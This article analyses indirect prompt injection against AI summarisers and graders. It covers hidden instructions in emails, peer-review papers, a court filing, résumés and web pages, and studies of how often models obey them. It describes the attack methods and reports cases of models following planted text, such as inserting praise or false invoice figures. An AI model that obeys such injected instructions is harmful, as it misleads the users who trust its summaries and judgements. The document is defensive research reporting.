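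He wrote two versions of an email about an invoice. They looked the same on screen apart from a little extra blank space, but one contained hidden text with an injected instruction and a different set of facts. A reader of that version saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009, so nearly half of the material to be summarised was hidden from the reader.

Before running anything, Gibney chose four statements to look for in the summaries, which kept him from later picking the differences that made the result look strongest. He then ran each version ten times.

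| What the summary contained | Ordinary email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| The false amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date and time, 3 September 2026 at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The name of a person in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The true deadline, 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. No summary mixed the two sets of facts or indicated that the email contained conflicting information. The altered summaries mostly arrived sooner than the ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter, but a difference of a second or less would not alert anyone.

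The model summarised the ordinary email correctly every time, so general inaccuracy can't explain the false figures. That makes this stronger evidence than a screenshot of a single strange answer.

The ten runs provide little more evidence than one would, because Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero. At that setting, the model gives nearly the same answer to the same input each time. The runs show that the result was stable for this email, but not how often it would happen with other emails, other models or the temperature settings that products use. Gibney acknowledges these limits. He also notes that the test combined concealment with an instruction, so it cannot separate their effects.

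Because he used invented data in a temporary account, there was no victim, and no company had a product to fix. The test shows what happens to a reader when all the protections are missing. Larger measurements are needed to find out how often commercial assistants come close to this.

Unlike a false security alert, this replacement would be obvious to anyone who glanced at the original email, which contained the true deadline. But a clerk working from the summary might enter the wrong amount in a payment schedule, because an invoice for €46,200 is unremarkable and would give them no reason to check.

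### What vendors treat as a flaw

In 2023 and 2024 Google closed reports of false summaries as intended behaviour, whereas in 2026 Microsoft gave one a number, a severity rating and a fix. Attitudes may have changed in those years, but the difference is also partly due to how the industry classifies flaws. The usual categories are leaks of private information, unauthorised changes to information, and loss of service. A misleading summary may not clearly fit any of these, because it leaves the email, the account and the files unchanged.

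Microsoft's advisory describes malicious emails that cause Copilot to present "authoritative-looking phishing messages", yet its title calls the flaw an information disclosure vulnerability. The advisory explains the title by saying that the links could lead to private data leaving the company.

The severity score also gives more weight to the possible leak than to the false alert. STAR Labs rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale, with a high rating for loss of secrecy, a low one for unauthorised changes and none for loss of service. With no loss of secrecy and the other ratings unchanged, the CVSS formula gives 4.3, so a false alert alone would have ranked as a medium flaw.

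A reporting system that gives most weight to leaks will tend to put replaced summaries near the bottom of the queue. Gibney's altered invoice contained no link and sent no data anywhere, but it could have cost a company more than a leaked chat message would. Microsoft may be taking a broader view, since it also lists a flaw named *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026).

The word "fixed" also needs care, because a company can completely close the reported route and still leave the model vulnerable to injected instructions. Microsoft's investigation found causes in how links were displayed and handled. Changes there can stop a dangerous link from working or private text from leaking, but they do not guarantee that Copilot will never again repeat a sentence that an outsider asked it to add.

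None of these cases has a known victim, but that is less reassuring than it would be for a stolen database. A person deceived by the Gemini alert would remember a warning from Google. An investigator who opened the email afterwards would see an ordinary message, and a new summary might differ from the first. Unless the platform had kept the original summary and the context used to produce it, little would connect the loss to the assistant. Phishing emails with injected instructions do circulate, but finding one in an inbox doesn't establish that an assistant obeyed it or that the recipient acted on the result.

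## Slanted verdicts on papers, court filings, reports and products

A slanted verdict is harder to check than a false summary. A clerk who doubts the summary of an invoice can open the email and read the amount, but a paper or a job application contains no correct answer to compare a verdict with. The verdict also has the usual length and tone, so it looks like the judgement the user asked for. A user who reads the whole paper and rates it lower than the assistant did still can't tell whether the verdict was slanted, because two honest experts might disagree just as much.

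Researchers can measure a slant by comparing a model's average scores with and without the injected instruction over many runs. If the average rises from 6 out of 10 to 7, the instruction has added a point, but a reader who sees a single 7 can't tell whether the instruction affected it.

In most published cases, somebody found an instruction in a document, but nobody knows whether it ever led an assistant to give a more favorable verdict. The evidence about effects comes mainly from separate experiments.

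### Academic papers

Conferences and journals ask researchers to review papers before accepting them. Some reviewers now give this work to a chatbot, and some authors have tried to exploit this. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified 17 preprints (manuscripts posted online before peer review) with hidden text that asked AI tools for a favourable review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Most of the papers were in computer science.

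Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched again on 7 July and found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend accepting the paper, and two to do both. The other three gave the model an outline for the review that included some minor faults. A review that followed the outline would look balanced, since people expect a reviewer to find something wrong.

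Lin calls the count of 18 papers with hidden text a lower bound. All 18 were on the preprint site arXiv, and the same searches found none on four other preprint sites. But an author could put hidden text in the version for reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly, and outsiders can't search a conference's submissions.

A co-author at KAIST called the hidden text inappropriate and announced the paper's withdrawal from the forthcoming ICML conference. A co-author at Waseda defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers from using AI.

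Lin rejects this defence because all 18 papers contained requests that favoured their authors. A real trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, either through a neutral request or through one that produced an obviously wrong review. The ICML organisers' 2026 trap, which used two random phrases, would meet this standard. But Lin does not conclude that every author set out to deceive. Seven of the papers contained identical text, which suggests that authors were copying it from one another.

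Neither Nikkei Asia nor Lin shows that any of these papers received a better review. Lin cites a December 2024 experiment by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own informal test, hidden requests made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments.

### What the conferences did

ICML stated on 11 July 2025 that, under its *Publication Ethics*, it is scientific misconduct for an author to hide text in a paper to get a favourable review from a language model. The conference had forbidden reviewers to write their reviews with such models, but the organisers did not accept this as an excuse. They compared hiding the text to trying to bribe a reviewer, which is misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes.

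The organisers learned of the practice only after choosing the papers. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but did not withdraw the acceptances, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. They did report the authors to ICML's oversight committee and board.

Other organisers were less lenient. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes an author whose submission a major conference had rejected for containing hidden text. The conference's policies did not explicitly forbid hidden text, and the author had added it without asking the co-authors.

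ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* for 2026 bans any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organisers to reject every paper by the same author, even if some co-authors didn't know about the injected text. This is harsh on an innocent co-author, but the organisers would struggle to establish who had edited a file.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treats hidden requests for positive reviews as attempted collusion. If a reviewer's language model then produces a positive review, ICLR's 2026 policy holds both the author and the reviewer accountable, because reviewers are responsible for whatever the model writes. That seems fair when the reviewer had the model write the whole review, but less fair when the conference supplied the tool.

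NeurIPS (2026) announced in its handbook a planned experiment in which reviewers could use a language model for some of their papers but not others. The permitted model would be available through OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews, so it would be a built-in assistant.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Lin explains that every paper received an AI-generated review, without a score, alongside the human ones. Senior members of the programme committee saw the AI review before the authors and reviewers did. A slanted AI review is more likely to stand out when the committee can compare it with several human reviews of the same paper.

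NeurIPS prohibits authors from using prompt injection. Its handbook also warns reviewers of a "gray zone" in which authors adjust their writing so that a language model will judge it favourably. Such text contains no instruction that could be detected. The handbook asks reviewers to keep this in mind, partly to be fair to authors who wrote for human readers.

The ICML trap is some evidence that hidden requests could reach a model. It exposed about 1% of all reviews, though Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only some of the most careless cases. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the organisers' instruction more than 80% of the time. That rate doesn't measure how often a hidden request would obtain a favourable verdict, since a model can add two odd phrases to a review without changing its conclusion.

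The traps can also lead to unfair verdicts. The Transmitter reports that Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same hidden prompt in all four papers she reviewed for NeurIPS and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. The committee told reviewers who asked about the prompts not to penalise the papers. Reviewers who did not ask could still have blamed the authors, as Sören Auer at first did.

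### Court filings

Hidden text in a court filing is also unfair to the opposing side, which can't answer an argument it doesn't see. In October 2025 a plaintiff without a lawyer sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. On 24 July 2026 the plaintiff filed a motion, using hidden text to ask any AI model to agree with the motion and treat an earlier ruling by the clerk as a mistake. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines* describes this as apparently the first confirmed prompt injection attempt aimed at an American court.

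According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, someone at the court noticed unusual white space in the filings and looked more closely. The court ordered the plaintiff to explain. The plaintiff's next filings contained more hidden text, this time jokes and a link to a video.

On 6 August, Judge Walter Spader Jr. withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically because of the hidden text, but allowed the case to continue with paper filings. He compared the text to an ex parte communication, in which one side approaches the judge without the other's knowledge. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling, but Spader held that the attempt itself was wrong. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length.

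A Connecticut rule already required people to verify what AI tools produce for their filings. Spader pointed out that this rule addresses unreliable output, such as invented cases, and does not cover someone who corrupts the input to another person's tool. He relied instead on the court's general authority over its own proceedings. He also cited a Brazilian decision, using Google's Gemini to translate it. Masnick and Moody report in *Prompt injection stories* that a Brazilian labour court had fined lawyers earlier in the year for a similar attempt.

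The plaintiff called the hidden text an audit of the court. In an email to 404 Media, the plaintiff argued that only two outcomes were possible: either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the instruction, or it used AI and the text would reveal this. But a judge could instead receive a slanted summary and never learn why. The request also fails Lin's test for a genuine trap, because a neutral request would have detected AI just as well without favouring the plaintiff.

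404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. That reply is weak evidence that the model had detected the text earlier, because the question mentioned prompt injection. One trial is also little evidence of how other tools would behave.

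Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, had warned of this danger about a year earlier in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a thought exercise he hoped would prove unnecessary. He imagined a court's AI tool writing a summary that dwells on one argument and ignores another, approving a filing that breaks the rules, or moving a case up the queue. He did not know how well existing court tools resisted such manipulation. Masnick and Moody expect the risk to grow as more courts adopt AI summaries.

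### A report on tokenised deposits

The plaintiff admitted adding the hidden text, but a company can also benefit from an injected instruction without knowing about it. In April 2026, a report from the company RWA.io on tokenised deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens) turned out to contain hidden instructions on two pages for AI models to present RWA.io favourably in their summaries.

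Pilsoo Kim, a senior researcher at the Korea Financial Telecommunications & Clearings Institute, noticed the text when he converted the file to plain text. He alerted Rich Turrin, who had written about the report the day before. Turrin writes in *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* that RWA.io's chief executive was unaware of the text but accepted responsibility and was looking for its source. Turrin does not blame the company. He suspects that a hired editor or formatting expert added the text, but gives no evidence of who did.

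RWA.io is in much the same position as the trustees in the charity example. A rule that punished whoever benefited could punish a company for a contractor's work, though it would be easy to apply.

Turrin uploaded the report to four chatbots and asked which company was the recommended solution or leading source in the field. The question closely matched the hidden text. SuperGrok, ChatGPT and Claude named RWA.io, and Gemini named something else. Claude also warned that the file contained hidden instructions to promote the company.

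Turrin's test can't establish his conclusion that the instruction deceived SuperGrok and ChatGPT, because he did not ask the same question about a copy of the report without the hidden text. RWA.io published the report, so a chatbot might have named the company without the instruction. Claude's answer was the most useful of the four because its warning gave the reader a reason to discount the recommendation.

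### The Wharton grading study

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) compared how language models graded papers with and without an injected instruction to give full marks, a comparison that Turrin's test lacked. They ran about 40,000 trials at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

The researchers used 144 papers. Half were student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and half were longer, professional research papers. Each model gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and writing quality, up to a total of 10. The researchers designed the scale so that ordinary papers would score near the middle, which left room for scores to rise.

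They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were among the most capable models available, and the smaller, older GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2 ran both with no reasoning before the answer and with a little. Each model graded the original and six altered versions of every paper, ten times each. The repetitions were important because scores could vary between runs at the temperature used, 1.0.

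The instructions raised scores across the three frontier models by an average of about 2.6 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of a point out of ten. The researchers call this negligible for most grading. It might still matter where many papers compete for a few places, because a small advantage can move a paper from just below the cut-off to above it.

The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed no effect of practical importance. Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose by more than 10 percentage points in some conditions. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by an average of nearly 20 points, enough to turn a 5 into almost a 7. A student or employer who receives the grade usually doesn't know which model produced it.

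The models hardly ever mentioned the instruction. The three frontier models did so in 1.4% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 in only 0.1%, and GPT-4o mini never. A teacher using Claude would usually get a fair grade, while one using GPT-4o mini would get an inflated grade. Neither would be likely to learn that the student had tried to influence it, so they could not take the lack of a warning as evidence that the grade was sound.

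The study is good evidence that simple injected instructions had little effect on the best models of early 2026 when those models graded on a fixed scale. The researchers did not refine their instructions to get around the models' resistance, and they warn that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects. They also measured scores, while most built-in assistants write prose. Measuring scores would not detect a summary that favours an author by leaving out a weakness.

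### Résumés

Employers face the same problem with job applications. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy report finding hidden instructions in real résumés on the job site Indeed, where they both work, but they give no count. To measure the possible effect, they built a test system in which a language model compares résumés with an employer's criteria.

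The model labels each criterion from 0 to 4, where 0 means the résumé contains no evidence that the applicant meets it. Akdemir and Levy counted an attack as successful if adding an instruction to the résumés caused a statistically significant drop in the share of zeros. They tested ten instructions on five OpenAI models in 24 set-ups, for a total of 1,200 experiments. The set-ups differed, for example, in how the application marked the résumé text and whether it warned the model about manipulation. Each experiment covered 485 criteria across 50 job-applicant pairs.

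| Model | Successful attacks, all set-ups | Safest set-up | Least safe set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 10% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 0% | 60% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 20% | 90% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 0% | 100% |

The 52.1% is the share of experiments with gpt-4.1-mini in which zeros became significantly rarer across the whole group, not the share of applicants whose labels the instructions inflated. The experiments measured only the labels, so they don't show whether anyone would have gained an interview.

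All ten instructions succeeded against gpt-4.1-mini in its least safe set-up and none did in its safest, so an employer could not judge how far to trust its labels from the model's name alone. The models tested are now old and all come from one company. The tests were entirely in English, and the researchers suspect that instructions in other languages could do more damage.

Akdemir and Levy would rather make the instructions ineffective than punish applicants. They point out that an applicant may be desperate for work, or may have used a résumé tool that added the text without permission. Conferences that reject all of an author's papers are much stricter, though authors can have innocent explanations too.

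### "Summarize with AI" buttons

A slanted grade or label affects one document, but some companies have also tried to influence an assistant's later answers. In February 2026, Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* described companies' web buttons that open the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

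Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct examples from 31 companies. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, and they worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons were available online and were marketed as a way for companies to gain a presence in AI memory.

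These buttons put their text where the user types, so the assistant receives it as the user's own request. The instruction in RWA.io's report, by contrast, reached the model as part of the content it was reading. The button's text is therefore not an indirect prompt injection under the definition used here, even though the user didn't write it and in most cases didn't read it. Labelling web pages as untrusted content would not help, since the instruction isn't in the page the assistant reads.

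The damage may also come much later. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog and, weeks later, asks the same assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant recommends the blog's owner because of a preference the click stored in its memory. As with the planted rule in M365 Copilot's memory, the documents behind the comparison would not reveal the cause. The user could find it in the assistant's list of saved memories, if the product displayed one and the user thought to look there.

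Microsoft's count shows that companies were attempting this but does not show whether they succeeded. The researchers report that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer occurred. They do not say how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants stored the preference or whether anyone bought something as a result. The sample comes from links in email, so it does not show how common the buttons are on the web.

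### Grok on X

Grok answers in public threads on X, so a single manipulated answer can reach many people. In *Prompt Inception*, the security company Guardio reports that a coordinated campaign exploited this by getting Grok to give out malicious links at scale in answer to innocent questions, such as where a video came from.

Someone who asks where a video came from expects a link and usually doesn't know the true source, so a malicious link looks like an ordinary answer.

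Unlike the donor in the charity example, the person who asks may be working with whoever wrote the post. A participant in a campaign could ask a harmless-looking question and leave Grok's answer for strangers to find. A platform that checked only whether the user had requested the information would not detect this. But other users can reply to a public answer and point out the error, which nobody can do with a private summary.

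Guardio mentions the campaign only briefly and gives no dates, number of answers or number of victims. It also doesn't establish whether Grok followed an instruction injected in the posts or repeated a false statement because it mistook a planted link for the source of the video.

Guardio asks whether someone could get Grok to repeat propaganda in the same way. In Guardio's own tests, Grok made a false political claim, but Guardio's researchers had supplied the manipulated input. The campaign is evidence that outsiders could influence the links Grok gave to other people, but not that they could change its verdict on whether a post was true.

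## How common injected instructions are and how often assistants obey them

Published figures on injected instructions can describe prevalence, the compliance rate or the number of people misled. Prevalence is the share of pages, emails or documents that contain an injected instruction. The compliance rate is the share of trials in which a model follows one. The number of people misled depends on both, and on how many people ask an assistant about the affected material and believe the answer.

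It is easy to confuse how common injected instructions are with how often assistants obey them or how often they fool anyone. An assistant may never read an instruction on a web page, or may obey it without fooling anyone.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most detailed count of injected instructions on the public web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, which they had collected from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations and then expanded with variants.

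Some matching pages, such as tutorials and news articles, only quote injected instructions, so two reviewers checked the matches, handling near-identical ones in groups. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, or 43%. Google ran a similar search of the same archive and also found that simple phrase matching mostly turned up harmless text, such as research papers and security articles.

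The 12,075 confirmed instructions were on 9,676 pages. That is about 8 pages per million URLs, or one in 124,000.

The researchers also searched for the phrases in Censys and Shodan, two services that index computers connected to the internet. This added 3,312 instructions, for a combined total of 15,387 on 11,722 pages. That total can't be turned into a rate because the Censys and Shodan searches returned only records that matched a phrase, whereas the Common Crawl figures also include pages where the researchers found nothing.

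Even the rate of 8 per million depends heavily on a few websites. The 9,676 pages belong to 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each, since an operator can add the same text to a whole site. The wording is also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar instructions into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the combined dataset.

Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injected instruction.

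### Who placed them and why

Website operators placed 80.6% of the injected instructions in Common Crawl on their own sites. People who had posted material on someone else's platform, such as a job advertisement or a shop listing, placed 17.6%. The remaining 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions.

Built-in assistants mostly read what outsiders post on a platform, so the job advertisements, listings and comments matter most for them. These account for 2,185 pages, fewer than 2 per million URLs. But the 1.2 billion URLs include every sort of website, so the rate on platforms alone could be much higher. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains overall, but elevated rates for job listings and shopping, even among some popular sites.

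The researchers also sorted the combined dataset by aim. An instruction could have several aims, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt automated processing | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
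| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions were requests for random or endlessly repeated output. They were aimed mainly at crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. The protective ones were objections to the reuse of copyrighted work or personal profiles. The people who placed them may well have had a legitimate grievance against AI companies and no interest in what an assistant told its user.

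The 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputation are closest to the slanted verdicts on papers and products. They include 1,040 promotions of content or products, 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. They make up about a tenth of the 15,387 instances in the dataset, so citing the whole dataset as attempts to mislead readers would exaggerate the number about tenfold. A single website accounts for 541 of the 1,521, so the total is also a poor guide to how many authors were involved.

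Google found a similar mixture of pranks, promotion, attempts to keep AI away and a few malicious instructions. It also found instructions from some website owners who wanted summaries to include helpful context. Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no number of pages, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google counted only attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious and put promotion in a separate category, so the 32% does not show that attempts to slant summaries became more common. Google sells AI assistants and security services, which gives it an interest in how people see the threat.

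### What the search could not find

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses instructions with unfamiliar wording, most instructions in other languages and any that appear only in images. The researchers report that 99% of the instructions were explicit commands for the model to abandon its task, but this is partly because they searched for phrases of that kind and were unlikely to find many subtler requests.

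A website can also show an instruction only to particular AI systems and give Common Crawl's crawler an ordinary page. And the archive contains few pages that require a login, so it provides almost no evidence about injected instructions in private inboxes, shared documents or job applications. The rate there could be higher or lower than 8 per million.

In another respect, the count overstates what an assistant would encounter. Just over half of the 15,387 instructions were in headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. A crawler may read headers, but an assistant that receives only the text of the page does not.

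### Instructions in email

Outside researchers can't search people's inboxes the way they search web archives, so the evidence about email comes mainly from companies that sell email security. These companies see a great deal of email, but they also benefit when customers worry about its security.

Microsoft (2026), which sells the email filter Defender, shows how a count can go wrong. Its researchers searched messages for certain invisible characters that people associate with injected instructions. An early version of the search flagged ordinary messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft corrected this, the search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

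A phishing campaign about business loans produced about 96% of the matches, which had looked like a sudden wave of prompt injection. The senders had used the characters to disguise words such as "funding" from spam filters, and the messages that the researchers sampled contained no instructions to an assistant.

An injected instruction in an email can also target a security tool instead of the recipient's assistant. Scholten and Filar (2026), who work for the email protection company Sublime Security, report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections the company had been seeing tried to get AI security tools to classify a message as harmless. If such an attack succeeds, the recipient gets a phishing email that a filter should have stopped, though their assistant may still summarise it correctly.

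On 7 October 2026, Barracuda, another seller of email security, described a campaign aimed at both the recipient and the assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open and, in case the recipient had overlooked the email, hidden text that could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent.

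Barracuda's report is evidence that criminals have put such instructions in real phishing emails, whereas the Gemini and Copilot cases were demonstrations. But the company did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the hidden text shows what the sender wanted but not whether any assistant obeyed.

### 5,200 summaries by 13 models

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey the instructions the team had found on the web. They randomly chose 100 distinct instructions, each with a page that contained it, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, the page's HTML, the server's complete response, and a structured snapshot of the page in a browser. The researchers read all 5,200 results to see whether the model had followed the instruction or mentioned it.

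The models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest for plain text, at 3.9%, compared with 1.1% for both HTML and snapshots and 0.2% for complete responses. Small models given plain text obeyed most often, at 8%. In the table, size means a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Models | Trials | Obeyed | Mentioned the injection | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
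| Small, up to 8 billion parameters (3 models) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium (5 models) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, 70 billion or more (3 models) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed, size not public (2 models) | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The researchers suggest that structure helps because it lets a model detect that a passage is hidden or separate from the main text. Plain text lacks those signs, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

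Some of the difference between formats arises because a model can't obey instructions in a page it fails to process. HTML and complete responses are long, and the models gave no usable answer to 20.3% and 25.8% of them, respectively. Excluding these failures raises the compliance rates only slightly, to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for complete responses, so both rates remain lower than for plain text. The difference may still be somewhat exaggerated, because the small models were both the most likely to obey and the most sensitive to long pages.

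The plain-text figure could also be too low because stripping a page down to its text removes headers and comments in the code, so some plain-text versions may not have contained the instruction.

In six trials, a model pointed out the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. Most of the time, the models neither obeyed the instruction nor mentioned it, so a user would have received an ordinary summary with no sign that someone had tried to influence it.

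There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the 1.6% figure for built-in assistants. First, it combines injected instructions with different aims, and a model's response to a demand for random numbers is little evidence of how it would respond to a request for praise. Second, a reviewer may not notice compliance that makes a summary slightly too kind, which is harder to recognise than a page of random numbers.

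The average also hides differences between models. Each of the thirteen models produced 400 summaries. If one had obeyed in 80 of them (20%) and the others never had, the average would still have been about 1.5%. Forcepoint's unprotected email summariser obeyed its single instruction in all ten runs, and the Wharton study found almost no effect on some models' grades and a large effect on others. Users of a built-in assistant get whichever model the platform has chosen, and platforms that produce huge numbers of summaries have a financial reason to choose a small one.

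### Twelve consumer assistants

Testing finished products avoids some of these problems. *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, from the search marketing publication Search Engine World, describes a test conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. The idea came from a client who worried about what a third-party page might lead assistants to tell customers.

The testers invented a brand of wireless earbuds and wrote a fake review page for it. In the page they hid instructions for AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and to add a code to the answer. Each assistant received its own copy of the page with its own code, so a code in an answer would prove that the assistant had obeyed. The testers pasted its link into each assistant and asked what a buyer should know. They checked the server's records to see which assistants had fetched the page.

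Nine had. Mistral summarised the review accurately and then added the praise and the code. The other eight did not obey, and three of them (Claude, Grok and Kimi) warned the user about the page.

Excluding ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI, which never read the instruction, the headline result of one in twelve becomes one in nine. ChatGPT said that it couldn't retrieve the page. Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name, and Meta AI produced a buying guide for earbuds it had no information about. Perplexity fetched the page twice but told the user both times that it had been unable to.

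Eleven of the assistants had only one run each. An assistant that obeys one time in five would pass a single test 80% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that the other eight are safe. The testers also deliberately made the instruction obvious and used links pasted into chat windows, so the test provides little evidence about less obvious instructions or about the assistants inside email services and shops. However, at least one widely available assistant still obeyed a crude instruction in mid-2026.

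The page also contained a visible, unsourced claim that the battery stopped holding a charge after about three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, four (Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE) repeated the claim as fact, and the other four called it anecdotal or unverified. A compliance rate doesn't count false statements like this, but this one reached more users as fact than the hidden praise did.

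### How many people are misled

As a rough estimate, if people asked for a billion summaries of pages chosen at random from the crawl, about 8,000 would involve a page with an injected instruction. At the 3.9% rate for plain text, assistants would obey in about 310 of those cases. Some of those 310 summaries would contain obvious nonsense, which would annoy readers but not mislead them.

But this calculation should not reassure users of any particular product much, because attackers don't choose their targets at random. Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 customers of one email service the same email containing an injected instruction. However rare such instructions are on the web, all 10,000 customers receive one. If the service's assistant summarises every message and obeys the instruction 5% of the time, 500 people will see a false summary. The prevalence and obedience rates don't show how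 many of them will believe it.

Zscaler's July 2026 report *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* shows how easily a test result can turn into a claim about victims. The security company, which sells a service that detects pages with injected instructions, describes two campaigns on real websites. One site posed as software documentation and contained instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler linked it to ten code repositories that led to similar sites. The other site imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and contained instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one.

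Zscaler built its own agent, with tools for browsing and making payments, and ran it with 26 models. No real money was at risk, and the agent had no spending limit. Four of the models paid for the fake licence. In the DeBank test, two models accepted the false site as genuine in some conditions, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. These figures count the models that failed, so they are not comparable with the share of summaries in which models obeyed. Zscaler also tested an agent that can make payments, which is a different product from an assistant that summarises a page.

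Zscaler describes these results as "demonstrating measurable real-world impact", although the payments took place only in its test environment. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes. Even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an AI agent made it, because the site also asked human visitors to pay.

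There may have been victims even though none were confirmed, because someone whose agent wasted three dollars might never notice. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the scammer may have chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

Still, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns resulted in "financial losses". The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. Zscaler had found real websites with injected instructions and had tested models that obeyed them, but had not identified anyone who lost money.

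## Why readers believe what the assistant says

Security researchers usually assume that readers will believe a false summary because of trust transfer, which means that people believe a statement more when it comes from the assistant. Permiso made this claim about Copilot without testing it on readers.

The argument has three premises:

1. Readers attribute the answer to the platform or its assistant, not to whoever wrote the document.
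2. They believe a statement from the assistant more than they would believe the same statement in the document.
3. They seldom compare the answer with the document.

If these hold, an author with a stake in a claim gains by having the assistant make it instead of making it in the document. When a charity's annual report calls its finances strong, a sensible donor discounts the claim because charities like to look healthy. The same claim in the assistant's summary looks like an independent assessment, and a donor who never opens the report won't see anything there that contradicts it.

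A summary can also mislead without any trust transfer. If the injected instruction is in hidden text, the donor never sees the claim in the document itself, so they only have to believe the summary to be misled. Trust transfer affects how much an author gains by using the assistant instead of stating the false claim openly in the document.

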